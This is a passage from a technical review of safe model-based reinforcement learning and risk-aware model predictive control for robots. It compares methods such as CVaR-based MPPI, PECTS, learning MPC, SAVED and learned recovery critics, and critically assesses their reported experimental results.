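In a running task with a low ceiling, where the planner learned its model from scratch, it also broke the height limit much less often than the average-cost planner, which had the same penalty for violations. The other two tasks give less evidence of how the planner handles ignorance, because Vlastelica and colleagues replaced the learned networks with noisy copies of the true simulator. In one of them, a robot arm slid a box along the table where its grip was unreliable, instead of lifting it, and dropped it in fewer than 20% of runs.

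Researchers disagree about how to carry the two uncertainties through a rollout. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that merging them at every step can make the predicted spread too large over several steps, and proposes filtering out the effect of noise on long-term predictions. Filtering out the noise may improve average performance, but a risk estimate must include its effect, because a gust can cause a crash even when the model is perfect.

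### Planning for the worst network

*Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) takes the cautious approach to disagreement between networks. Each of four or five networks simulates its own rollout of a plan, and a learned classifier marks the states that violate a constraint. The plan's cost at each step is the highest cost in any network's rollout. The planner keeps the highest-reward plans among those that satisfy the constraint. If none do, it keeps those with the lowest cost, which gradually moves the search towards safe plans.

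They tested it in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach goals and avoid hazards. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three random seeds:

| Task | Robust cross-entropy | Ordinary cross-entropy | Random shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, harder | 231 | 746 | 601 |
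| Car, easier | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, harder | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The reward was slightly lower than with the other planners. The ordinary cross-entropy planner combined reward and violations into a single score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the worst network and how much from putting the constraint first. The horizon was only eight steps, and the robot still had to violate constraints to learn what they were.

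### CVaR with simulated disturbances

A chance constraint treats a scrape and a high-speed crash alike. Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022), in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, add a measure of severity to MPPI. Their controller does the following at every control step:

1. Draw M plans and simulate each one once without disturbances to get its ordinary cost.
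2. Simulate each plan N more times with random disturbances, and add up a risk cost for each rollout.
3. Average the worst fraction of these N risk costs to get the plan's CVaR.
4. If the CVaR exceeds a limit, add a multiple of it to the plan's ordinary cost.
5. Calculate the MPPI weights from the new costs and average the plans.

The number of disturbed rollouts is M × N. With 1,024 plans and 300 rollouts per plan, the controller simulated 307,200 rollouts of 30 steps each at every control step.

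Yin and colleagues compared the CVaR controller with ordinary MPPI by racing a small car around a 10.9-metre track with ten obstacles. To keep the comparison fair in computation, both controllers got the same total number of rollouts. In 100 simulated laps with normally distributed disturbances, the CVaR controller had 80% fewer collisions at about the same lap time. It had at least 50% fewer with uniform noise and with occasional sudden jumps. In these simulations, the planner drew its disturbances from the same noisy model that moved the car, which isn't possible with a real car.

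On a real 1/28-scale car, the number of collisions fell from 20.3 to 9.0 per lap over ten laps, while the average lap time rose from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. Nine collisions in a seven-second lap is still far from safe. The CVaR term is a penalty that other costs can outweigh, and the risk cost includes distance from the centre of the track, so the limit doesn't correspond to any probability of collision. Stricter settings generally reduced collisions, though a very strict one made overall performance worse.

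The controller ran 44 times per second on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card, with these 307,200 rollouts each time. At that rate, the card simulated over 400 million steps of the car model every second. The paper's headline rate of about 80 times per second was for a third as many rollouts.

*Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) uses CVaR for ignorance as well as noise. In its simulations, a robot arm had to push a box into a slot whose position was known only roughly. The controller tried each of 64 plans with 16 possible slot positions and calculated the CVaR of the worst safety margin. Requiring the average margin of the worst 5% of outcomes to be non-negative implies a chance constraint, because at least 95% of outcomes must be safe. This requirement also accounts for the severity of violations. If 3% of outcomes violate the limit by 1 cm and the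 next 2% clear it by 5 cm, the average is positive and the plan passes, but it fails if the violations are 1 metre.

That implication holds for the exact CVaR, but not for an estimate from 16 rollouts. The worst 5% of 16 rounds up to a single rollout, and there is a 44% chance that none of the 16 comes from the true worst 5%. The arm completed the task in 82% of 11 trials when the controller used the worst 5%, compared with 55% when it averaged the worst half. Contact with the outside of the slot fell from 27% of trials to none. Eleven trials are too few to establish the difference in success. The smallest recorded margin was still negative, at −23 mm, so the absence of outside contact doesn't mean the constraint held.

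Each control step took about 1.2 seconds on one processor core, 24 times the 50 milliseconds available. Yin and colleagues simulated 300 times as many rollouts in a fraction of that time because a car model is much simpler than contact physics and a graphics card runs thousands of rollouts in parallel.

### PECTS

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) combines an ensemble with a learned barrier function. Its method, PECTS, learns the initially unknown dynamics, reward and safe states from recorded steps and from a safety sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe.

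The barrier function h is a neural network trained to be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A planner could simply require h to stay positive, but PECTS also limits how fast it may fall. At every simulated step, the expected next value must be at least 95% of the current one:

$$\mathbf{E}[h(s')] \ge 0.95\,h(s)$$

A robot may therefore approach a wall, but more and more slowly as h gets close to zero. Calculating this expectation exactly would take more sampling inside every rollout. PECTS avoids this by limiting how steep h can be. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a network predicts the next state with mean μ and covariance Σ, the following condition is sufficient under that network's prediction:

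$$\Gamma = h(\mu) - 0.95\,h(s) - L\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} \;\ge\; 0$$

The last term is a deduction for noise. Take h(s) = 0.40, h(μ) = 0.39 and L = 1. If the predicted spread √tr Σ is 0.005, then Γ = 0.39 − 0.38 − 0.005 = 0.005 and the step passes. If the spread is 0.02, Γ is −0.01 and the step fails. The controller accounts for ignorance separately, by using different networks to check different rollouts of the same plan and treating the plan as unsafe if any check fails. This is stricter than counting violations, but it also makes the planner more cautious as the number of rollouts grows. If each rollout independently had a 1% chance of failing a check, the planner would reject the plan 18% of the time with 20 rollouts and 63% of the time with 100.

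At each control step, the planner works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of smooth action sequences around the previous plan, and simulate each one with several rollouts.
2. If any rollout of a sequence fails the check at some step, replace the sequence's actions up to that step with those of a randomly chosen sequence that is still safe. Update the simulated states, keep the remaining actions and continue.
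3. Use MPPI weights to move the centre of the sampling distribution towards sequences with high rewards.
4. Draw and check another batch around the new centre, and execute the first action of the best sequence in it.
5. If every sequence fails at the same step, reset the centre to zero and start again.
6. After five failed attempts, switch to recovery. Ignore the reward and the constraint, and look for the plan with the largest Γ, giving early steps more weight.

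Replacing only the beginning of a sequence saves samples, because a sequence with one bad early action may still have a useful ending. Kaypak and colleagues compare this to the resampled rollouts of *Safe Beyond the Horizon*. They execute a single sequence instead of the MPPI average because an average of safe sequences may be unsafe, as in the tree example.

They tested PECTS in simulation with three vehicles: a unicycle-like robot that sets its forward and turning speeds directly, a car with steered wheels, and a point mass that controls its acceleration. Each had to follow a circle between two walls and to reach a goal among obstacles. The closest baseline, PETS with a classifier, subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every simulated state that a learned classifier considers unsafe. The other three, PPO-Lag, CPO and CUP, learn a policy without planning and trained for 5,000 episodes instead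 of 500. The table gives the average reward for the circle or the success rate for the goal, with the share of episodes without a violation in brackets:

| Task | PECTS | PETS with classifier | PPO-Lag | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1195 (100%) | 1275 (100%) | 1234 (97.9%) | 528 (94.7%) | 1137 (76.6%) |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% (100%) | 90.8% (100%) | 89.8% (94.5%) | 44.2% (99.7%) | 84.1% (91%) |
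| Car, circle | 1154 (100%) | 1239 (89.5%) | 1262 (94%) | 266 (100%) | 1267 (85.3%) |
| Car, goal | 98.0% (100%) | 77.4% (100%) | 3.4% (84.8%) | 0.3% (99.5%) | 4.5% (82.6%) |
| Point mass, circle | 1107 (100%) | 1149 (100%) | 1270 (100%) | 289 (99.9%) | 1240 (80%) |
| Point mass, goal | 100% (100%) | 99.5% (100%) | 99.3% (86.4%) | 100% (98.4%) | 98% (81.4%) |

PECTS was the only method without a violation in any task. Each figure comes from 200 episodes with each of five trained policies. If these 1,000 episodes were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the risk at about 0.3% per episode. The figures don't cover training. Early in training, the planner often found no acceptable plan and had to use recovery, but it never used recovery in the final tests.

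PETS with a classifier was just as safe in five of the six tasks and earned more reward on the circles, so much of the safety seems to come from planning with a learned model and learned safety labels. The barrier made the clearest difference with the car on the circle, probably because the car can't turn sharply. A classifier flags a simulated state only once it is unsafe, while the barrier restricts the approach to the wall before that.

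Kaypak and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set within a given number of steps. In an example episode with the car, the bound for 25 steps (half a second) was close to zero, but the bounds for 40 and 50 steps rose near the walls. They calculated these bounds using the true noise distribution, which a robot in the field wouldn't know. The circle episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so the evidence for safety over a whole episode comes from the tests rather than the bound.

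For the point mass, the safety sensor also treats a state as unsafe if the robot is approaching an obstacle too fast, using a distance that grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. The barrier learns about danger beyond the planning horizon partly from this hand-written rule. Kaypak and colleagues list the complexity of such sensors for vehicles with inertia as a limitation, and they haven't yet tested PECTS on a real robot.

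## How does past experience cover the risk beyond the planning horizon?

PECTS accounted for danger beyond its planning horizon partly with a hand-written rule about braking distance. Recorded runs can provide this information without a rule, because each one shows what happened from a given state until the run ended. A controller can simulate a plan for H steps, look up the stored risk of the state in which each rollout ends, and combine that risk with the simulation results.

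### The total risk of a plan

Suppose the system follows a plan u for H steps and then switches to the policy π that produced the recorded trajectories. As in the example of the car and the bend, the plan's total risk R(u) is the probability of failure within H steps plus the average later risk $\rho^{\pi}(x_H)$, where runs that have already failed count as 0. The two can be added because a run ends at its first failure. Under the Markov assumption, the later risk depends only on $x_H$, the state at the end of the plan.

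To estimate this from B rollouts, the controller gives every failed rollout a score of 1 and every other rollout the stored risk of its last state. The average score is the estimate:

$$\hat R(u) = \frac{1}{B}\left[F + \sum_{b\ \text{survived}} \hat\rho\bigl(x_H^{(b)}\bigr)\right]$$

Here F is the number of failed rollouts. The controller has to look up the risk of each final state and then average the risks, because averaging the states first can underestimate the risk. For example, if half the rollouts end near the left edge of a ridge and half near the right edge, their average position is in the middle, where the stored risk is low.

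R(u) is the risk of carrying out the whole plan and then following π, but an MPC controller executes one action and plans again. Its actual risk may be lower than R(u), if its later plans are better than π, or higher, if π came from a careful human driver and the controller isn't careful. The stored risk also goes out of date when the policy changes.

### Two plans compared

A car approaches a bend on a wet road. Plan 1 keeps most of its speed. Plan 2 brakes hard, which makes the car skid off the road more often within the horizon. The controller simulates each plan 200 times:

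| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that fail within the horizon | 4 (2.0%) | 10 (5.0%) |
| Stored risk of the survivors | 98 at 0.01, 98 at 0.10 | 190 at 0.01 |
| Added by the later risk | 5.4% | 0.95% |
| Total risk | 7.4% | 6.0% |

Plan 1 has less than half the risk of plan 2 within the horizon. Adding the risk beyond the horizon makes plan 1 the riskier of the two, because half of its surviving runs end in states from which one run in ten is expected to fail.

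The reversal depends on the stored value of 0.10. If the true risk of those states were below about 0.07, plan 1 would be better. The reversal also depends on chance in the simulation. The totals differ by 1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.8, so 200 rollouts are too few to establish which plan is safer. Each plan would need about 1,300 rollouts for this difference to equal two standard errors. Simulating both plans with the same random disturbances can reduce this number if the disturbances affect the two plans in similar ways.

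Using stored risk also reduces the amount of simulation needed. A rollout continued to its natural end would contribute only a 0 or a 1, which is noisier than a probability. For plan 1, estimating the total risk from complete rollouts with the same precision would take about 3.5 times as many rollouts, and each would be longer.

### How the errors add up

Both parts of the estimate can be wrong, because the model differs from the real system and the stored risk differs from the true risk. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, measured as total variation. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the real system assign to the same set of next states. Let ε be the largest error in the stored risk over all states where a rollout can end.

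Now imagine a simulated run next to a real run of the same plan, both starting from the same state. A standard property of total variation is that one can match up the random draws so that both runs move to the same next state with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The chance that they separate at some point in H steps is then at most Hδ. If they separate, their scores can differ by at most 1. If they stay together, they either both fail or both end in the same state, where the scores differ by at most ε. On average, therefore,

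$$\left|\mathbf{E}[\hat R(u)] - R(u)\right| \le H\delta + \varepsilon$$

The estimate also has sampling error, with a standard error of at most $1/(2\sqrt{B})$, or 3.5 percentage points for 200 rollouts. For each of the two plans above, the standard error was between 1 and 1.5 points.

With H = 30, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 5 percentage points, which is tight enough to reject a plan with a 20% risk but not to enforce a 1% tolerance.

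The bound grows with every simulated step. With H = 0 there would be no model error, but the controller would have no plans to choose between. A longer horizon gives the controller more room to improve on π, and may also allow a plan to return to states that the record covers well, where ε is smaller. For accuracy alone, another step is worth simulating only if it reduces the error of the stored risk by more than δ. The horizon should therefore be longer when the model is more accurate or the record is sparser.

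For a deterministic model, total variation doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones. If the predicted position is wrong by even one millimetre, δ is 1 and the bound is meaningless. These models need a bound based on distance, which also requires that the stored risk doesn't change abruptly between neighbouring states. With either bound, the errors have to be small wherever the candidate plans lead, not just on average over old data, because the search favours plans whose risk the controller underestimates.

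### Learning MPC

The controllers described in the rest of this section use past experience more simply than the formula for R(u) does. They check whether a plan is safe within the horizon and then use the record to decide whether its last state is acceptable, rather than adding two probabilities.

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, developed a version for tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track. It works as follows:

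1. Complete the task once without violating a constraint, however slowly. A race car could follow the middle of the track at low speed.
2. Store every state of this run, together with the cost that the run still incurred from there to the goal.
3. In the next run, consider only plans that satisfy the constraints and end exactly in a stored state. Choose the one with the lowest sum of simulated and stored cost.
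4. Execute the first action and plan again.
5. After the run, add its states and costs to the store.

The collection of stored states is called the sampled safe set. The stored cost is a Monte-Carlo quantity, since it comes from the actual outcome of a complete run. There is no need to average, because the system is deterministic and the same actions will lead to the same outcome again. If several runs passed through a state, the controller uses the lowest of their costs, as it is free to copy the best one:

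$$Q(x) = \min_{(i,t)\,:\,x_t^i = x}\;\sum_{k\ge t} \ell(x_k^i,u_k^i)$$

Here i is the index of the earlier run, and t is the step within that run. In terms of risk, the method treats every state in the set as having a risk of 0 and every other state as forbidden.

This solves the problem of the car that detects a bend too late. A car travelling at 30 metres per second just before the bend can't complete the lap, so that state never enters the set. The controller therefore can't choose a one-second plan that ends in that state, even though the plan itself contains no violation.

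Rosolia and Borrelli prove that, after the first successful run, the controller always has an acceptable plan. Suppose it has one now. After it executes the first action, the remaining actions still lead to the stored state at the end of the plan. In the earlier run, the controller took an action in that state and reached another stored state, so it can add the same action to the end and have a complete plan again. The same argument applies at every later step.

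The cost also provably never increases from one run to the next. At the start of a new run, the controller could repeat the previous run, so its best plan can't cost more than that run did. From then on, replanning either lowers the expected cost of finishing or leaves it unchanged.

In the simplest example, a system with two state variables and a horizon of four steps, the cost fell from 57.20 in the first run to 49.93 in the second, then converged to 49.92, almost exactly the optimum. In another example, a simulated car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16.

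The proofs assume that the controller knows the system exactly and that nothing random happens. Requiring a plan to end at one of a finite set of points also turns even a simple planning problem into a combinatorial one, which gets harder as the set grows.

### When the model isn't exact

Rosolia, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016), in *Autonomous Racing using Learning Model Predictive Control*, acknowledge that the assumption of an exact model does not hold for a race car. So at every step, their controller fits the parts of the model that describe speed and turning to data from nearby points of recent laps. It also fits smooth curves to the last two laps and lets a plan end anywhere between them, which avoids the combinatorial search.

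The controller was tested on one corner in CarSim, a detailed vehicle simulator, with a planning horizon of ten steps, or one second. Travel time fell with every attempt until it converged, and the car learned to brake before the corner, cut it and accelerate out. By the 45th attempt, one-step predictions of forward speed were off by at most 0.06 metres per second. The controller was fast enough to run on an embedded computer with a 900 MHz processor.

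The proofs no longer apply to this version, because the model has errors and no car has been in most of the states between two laps. That probably does little harm on an open corner. But if one lap passed an obstacle in the middle of the track on the left and the next passed it on the right, the states between them would include a collision.

*Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (Petrenz, Köhler and Borrelli, 2025) restored the guarantees for linear systems. The controller is given only a range for each uncertain parameter and a limit on the disturbances. It stores predicted regions instead of single states, each large enough to contain every state these uncertainties could produce. A new plan is acceptable if its final region fits inside a stored one or inside a weighted average of several. The paper proves that an acceptable plan then always exists and that the system always satisfies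 the constraints. The controller also narrows the parameter ranges as data comes in.

In simulation, the learning controller repeated a task 20 times on a mass attached to a spring and a damper. A similar controller without the learned terminal set needed a horizon of at least 22 steps to find any acceptable plan. With 25 steps, it had a cost of 159 and took 11.9 seconds to plan, on average. With a horizon of 12, the learning controller took 3.6 seconds and had a cost of 140, close to the optimum of 135. With a horizon of 6, its cost rose to 161. The stored regions could therefore replace about half the horizon without raising the cost, but not all of it. The system takes a new action every 0.1 seconds, so if these times are for a single step, even the faster controller is far too slow for real use.

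### SAVED

Requiring a plan to end exactly in a stored state doesn't work when the system is random and its dynamics are unknown, because almost no rollout will end in one. *Extending Deep Model Predictive Control with Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) instead tests whether the plan ends close to a stored state. Its algorithm, SAVED, starts from a few dozen successful but slow demonstrations. It trains an ensemble of five networks to predict the next state and another five to predict the remaining cost, which is the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal.

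The planner searches with the cross-entropy method and simulates each action sequence several times, keeping the same network throughout a rollout. It discards a sequence in two cases:

- More than a share 1 − β of its rollouts violate a constraint. This is a chance constraint within the horizon.
- Any of its rollouts ends further than a distance α from the nearest state of a successful run.

Thananjeyan and colleagues describe the second test as a density model of past successes. With their settings, it simply measures the distance to the nearest neighbour.

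They prove three properties in theory. The system always satisfies the constraints. If the first version of the controller eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so do all later ones. And the expected cost never increases from one version to the next. The proofs need much stronger assumptions than the algorithm does:

- The dynamics are known and the disturbances are bounded.
- β is 1, so no possible disturbance may cause a violation.
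- Plans end exactly in the set of past successes, whatever the disturbances do.
- From every state in this set, some policy can keep the system in the set forever. Thananjeyan and colleagues call this a strong assumption and note that it holds in the limit of infinite data.
- The planner solves its optimisation problem exactly and can choose among policies that react to each new state, not only among fixed lists of actions.

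The tests on a real robot met hardly any of these assumptions. The robot was a da Vinci surgical system, whose cables make its arms hard to position precisely. It had to speed up 100 hand-coded demonstrations while staying within 1 centimetre of a reference path. The planner had a horizon of ten steps and used β = 0.8 for drawing a figure of eight and β = 0.65 for tying a surgical knot. It could therefore accept a knot-tying plan even if 35% of the plan's rollouts left the permitted path.

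For the figure of eight, more than 80% of training attempts still succeeded, and the first half of the figure took 26 steps instead of about 40. For the knot, more than 75% of the first 50 attempts succeeded, and this training took about an hour. The finished controller then tied the knot in all 20 test runs, averaging 21.9 steps compared with 34 in the demonstrations. With only 20 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%.

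Two other learning methods succeeded in fewer than 5% of their attempts. One was PETS, trained on the same demonstrations and with the same kind of chance constraint, but without stored costs or a set of successes. It had to plan 20 or 30 steps ahead for the goal to fall within its planning horizon, and on the figure of eight it violated the constraint in almost every attempt. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that random search rarely finds an acceptable plan of that length. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because PETS had to satisfy the chance constraint with β = 1, the setting with which it did best.

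A simulated test measured how much the stored successes help SAVED. In four tasks where a point had to travel to a target, SAVED never violated a constraint. Without the requirement to end near a past success, it succeeded much less often, especially when there were obstacles. In an easy reaching task, the requirement made no difference.

### One success isn't proof of low risk

A single success proves that a state is safe in a deterministic system, but in a random system it proves only that the risk is below 100%. Suppose that runs from some state fail 30% of the time. After five visits, the chance that at least one run succeeded is 99.8%, and one success is enough to put the state in SAVED's set. The other four runs have no effect, even if they all failed, whereas a Monte-Carlo estimate would average all five outcomes as ones and zeros.

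A set of successes can also be far too small, because it leaves out every safe state that the robot hasn't visited and every state from which it stayed safe but didn't finish the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes the sets built from past successes as conservative and contrasts them with the much larger sets obtained by estimating the probability of a violation, as in Recovery RL. A larger set gives the controller more freedom, but finding its boundary requires collecting examples of failures.

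### Learning the margin of an imperfect policy

A learned safety margin can also give an estimate for states that no successful run has visited. In *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, a network estimates the worst future margin of a fixed policy, using discounted, bootstrapped updates. The policy is Shield MPPI, an earlier controller that uses a hand-designed distance function for safety. The new controller, Neural Shield MPPI, accepts a simulated step only if the learned margin doesn't shrink too fast, which is the same kind of limit that PECTS places on its barrier function. The limit applies to every step of the plan. The controller always uses the lower of the learned margin and the current measured one, so a state that already violates a constraint never counts as safe.

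The new controller can outperform Shield MPPI, the policy it learned from, by avoiding low-margin states while it still has a choice. A low margin means only that Shield MPPI, which doesn't drive very well, would get into trouble from that state. The new controller is therefore sometimes more cautious than necessary, since a better controller could have saved the car from a few of these states.

A simulated drone had to fly quickly through a narrow corridor close to the ground. With a horizon of ten steps, Shield MPPI reacted to the obstacles too late and often crashed, whereas the new controller began to descend before any obstacle came within its horizon. The new controller was the only one tested that never crashed at any horizon length. As its horizon grew, the share of flights that got through the corridor rose and then fell, because the drone stayed safe but more often failed to find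 the way in.

Longer plans are harder to find by random sampling, and the bound Hδ + ε doesn't include this difficulty.

### Resampled rollouts

Suppose that half of all random actions are unsafe at each step. After ten steps, only about one rollout in 1,000 is still safe. If the planner simulates 1,000 rollouts, about 999 of them are wasted, and the MPPI average depends on a single plan.

*Safe Beyond the Horizon* uses a remedy from particle filters, which track a hidden state with many simulated guesses. After each simulated step, the planner moves every rollout that has just violated the constraint to the current state of a randomly chosen safe rollout, much as PECTS does, and continues with the remaining actions. If no rollout is safe, the planner moves none of them and favors those with the smallest violations.

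In the example, nearly all 1,000 rollouts now contribute to the result. For a problem of this kind, the paper proves that the variance of the estimated best action grows like $2^H$ without resampling, and that resampling almost removes this growth when there are many samples.

In simulated races, Shield MPPI needed 40 sampled trajectories per step with resampling to be as safe as it was with 190 without resampling. With 50 samples, resampling reduced the collision rate by 74%. Neither version used the learned margin, so the improvement comes from resampling alone.

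With both the learned margin and resampling, 30 sampled plans of 15 steps were enough to race at 12 metres per second. The car left the track in 4% of the runs, compared with 46% for Shield MPPI and 98% for ordinary MPPI. The controller ran at 74 steps per second on a laptop processor.

Once resampling has replaced unsafe rollouts with safe ones, the share of rollouts that end safely doesn't measure how dangerous a plan is. A controller that needs the probability of an unsafe outcome has to simulate its chosen plan again without resampling.

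The paper also reports tests on a physical one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. In one, the researchers deliberately gave the controllers a cost function that rewarded collisions. Ordinary MPPI drove straight into the nearest boundary and Shield MPPI crashed at the first turn, but the new controller completed ten laps without a collision, though it swerved noticeably. In another, the target speed was set too high, and the two older controllers crashed but the new one did not. These demonstrations involved very few runs, but they suggest that a learned margin can keep a car on the track even when the rest of its objective is badly wrong.

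Safety still isn't guaranteed. The network only approximates the true margin, and the controller executes an average of safe plans, which may itself be unsafe.

### A recovery critic for a running robot

*Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (Zheng, Sood and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned margin to a simulated Unitree Go2 that has to get around a box while running towards it at 1.5 metres per second. A horizon of ten steps covers only 0.2 seconds, or about 30 centimetres of ground, so by the time the box appears in a rollout, the robot can no longer avoid it.

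Their critic estimates the lowest future clearance if a recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy is itself a planner with a horizon of 50 steps, which is much too slow to run inside every rollout. They therefore ran it in advance:

1. Collect states in which ten-step plans end, and add some random noise to them.
2. Run the recovery policy from each of these states until the robot gets past the box, comes too close to it, falls or runs out of time.
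3. Give each state along the way two training targets for its lowest future clearance, one Monte-Carlo and one bootstrapped.
4. Train the critic on both targets with equal weight, and multiply the squared error by five whenever the critic predicts too much clearance.

Starting from the states where plans end is a good idea because the error bound depends on how accurate the stored value is in those states.

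The factor of five makes the critic pessimistic. In the earlier example of a misleading average, half the runs from a state clear the limit by 5 metres and the other half violate it by 1 metre. The factor lowers the output with the lowest loss from +2 metres to 0. If slightly more than half the runs cleared the limit, the critic would still rate the state as safe, even though many runs would fail.

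The mixture of targets is harder to justify. Every run used to compute the targets is complete, so the Monte-Carlo target is always available, and no experiment tests either target alone. Runs that ended in a fall or ran out of time provide neither target, so in states from which the recovery policy often falls, the critic learns only from runs in which the policy didn't fall.

The planner works like MPPI, but it repeats the update several times with less noise each time. A plan is acceptable if it keeps at least 2 centimetres of clearance, respects the robot's physical limits and ends in a state for which the critic predicts a recovery. Only acceptable plans influence the update, and the best 32 of them carry over to the next round. If no plan is acceptable, the planner favours those with the smallest violations. It then executes the first action of the best acceptable plan rather than of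 an average, since an average of acceptable plans may not be acceptable.

Zheng and colleagues compared it with DIAL, a similar planner without the critic, in 50 randomised trials:

| Planner | Horizon (steps) | Collisions | Kept 2 cm clearance | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | 10 | 98% | 0% | 31 ms |
| DIAL | 20 | 68% | 20% | 114 ms |
| DIAL | 50 | 58% | 22% | 273 ms |
| DIAL with a one-step safety filter | 50 | 60% | 20% | 273 ms |
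| Critic, unacceptable plans excluded | 10 | 0% | 98% | 100 ms |
| Critic, safest acceptable plans preferred | 10 | 2% | 94% | 100 ms |
| Critic, unacceptable plans only penalised | 10 | 20% | 80% | 100 ms |

With no collisions in 50 trials, the upper limit on the collision risk is 5.8%, far below the 50-step planner's 58%. The difference between 0% and 2% is a single collision, which is too small to be meaningful.

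It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the critic. DIAL's horizon of 50 steps covers 1.5 metres, so its plans reached the box well in advance, yet the robot still hit it in more than half the trials. This was probably due in part to the objective, which rewards the robot for keeping its speed and posture, whereas the new planner excludes any plan that comes too close. The last row supports this explanation, since the collision rate was 20% with the same critic when bad plans were only penalised. The experiments did not include a ten-step planner that excludes unsafe plans but has no critic. Such a planner would presumably still react too late, but without that test the effect of the critic can't be separated from the effect of excluding unsafe plans.

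A planning time of 100 milliseconds is also too long for a robot that takes a new action every 20 milliseconds, so the simulation paused until the planner finished. In a separate test on a single manoeuvre, a version with a quarter of the samples and one round instead of two took 18.75 milliseconds on average. It avoided the box, but at five steps it found no acceptable plan. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this faster version in the 50 trials.

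All the tests were in simulation on flat ground, and the planner predicted motion using the robot's full physics. The model error δ was therefore close to zero, and the results depended almost entirely on the critic and the search. On a real robot, the term Hδ would no longer be negligible, although it would be smaller with a horizon of ten steps than with one of 50.

Another experiment bears on where a controller should apply its stored values. Zheng and colleagues added a limit on how fast the critic's value may fall at each step, like the one in Neural Shield MPPI, and ran 50 trials with a fixed box:

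| | Critic applied to the last state | Critic also limited at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Trials without a collision | 100% | 94% |
| Task completed | 94% | 66% |
| Share of acceptable plans | 72% | 31% |
| Steps without any acceptable plan | 4 | 493 |
| Average smallest clearance | 2.5 cm | 21.1 cm |

The stricter rule kept the robot much further from the box on average but caused more collisions. It often excluded every plan, so the planner had to choose among bad ones. In 154 of the 493 steps without an acceptable plan, the limit on a plan's intermediate steps had excluded at least one plan that would have ended in a recoverable state. The critic estimates what happens when the recovery policy takes over, but a plan that does something else first can lose some clearance on the way and still end safely.

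## In what other ways can learned risk guide the controller?

The controllers in the previous section simulate states and use past experience to evaluate the state where a plan ends. A learned risk estimate can also replace the simulation, trigger a switch to another policy, restrict a tree search or limit how the controller's settings may change.

### Predicting collisions without simulating states

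A robot with only a camera doesn't know where the obstacles are, so it can't simulate a collision with them. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a network to predict the collision directly. Its inputs are the current image and a planned sequence of H actions, and its output is the probability of a collision during those actions. The training examples come from past runs:

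1. Cut every recorded trajectory into windows of H steps.
2. Use the image at the start of the window and the H recorded actions as the input.
3. Label the window 1 if the robot collided during it, and 0 otherwise.

This is the "failure within H steps" label, but the network also takes the actions as input. Old runs can therefore remain useful after the policy changes, as long as they contain actions like those the controller now considers. At each step, the controller applied the network to a fixed list of candidates, such as 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds, and executed the first action of the candidate with the lowest cost.

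To detect unfamiliar scenes, Kahn and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks. They also used dropout, which switches off random units of a network so that repeated predictions differ. Let f be a network's output before the logistic function $L(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ turns it into a probability. The cautious estimate is

$$\tilde P = L\bigl(\text{mean}(f) + \lambda\,\text{std}(f)\bigr)$$

where the user chooses λ. If the mean of f is −4, the ordinary estimate is 1.8%. With a standard deviation of 3 and λ = 1, the cautious estimate is 27%. Adding the deviation before applying L matters because L is almost flat for large negative inputs, so even large disagreements in f would barely show in the probabilities.

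The controller multiplies this estimate by a collision cost that grows with the square of the speed v:

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \tilde P \, c\, v^2$$

Suppose the task cost is the squared difference from a target speed of 1.6 metres per second, c is 10 and the risk is the same at every speed. The best speed is then 1.6/(1 + 10P̃), which is 1.36 metres per second at a risk of 1.8% and 0.43 at 27%. The robot drives slowly where the networks disagree, so its early collisions are gentle, and it speeds up as the networks' predictions converge.

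In simulation, a quadrotor learned to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. Without the uncertainty term, it approached the target speed but collided at high speed during training. The term made the collisions slower, though a large λ also slowed the final flight. Kahn and colleagues then replaced the deviation with a constant to test whether the benefit came from the uncertainty estimates or just from general caution. Small constants didn't improve safety, and a large one improved it but greatly reduced performance. Raising the collision cost without the uncertainty term didn't help either.

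They then trained a real quadrotor to fly around one obstacle, starting from six human flights, two of which ended in crashes. A pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. With the uncertainty term, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but it didn't perform as well as the version without the term.

The evidence from a physical model car is weaker. After about 15 minutes of driving, both versions avoided a collision in almost 70% of runs. The cautious version had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second during training, but each version was trained only twice. If the ordinary version had 100 such crashes in its roughly 400 runs, a 13% reduction would be about one standard error.

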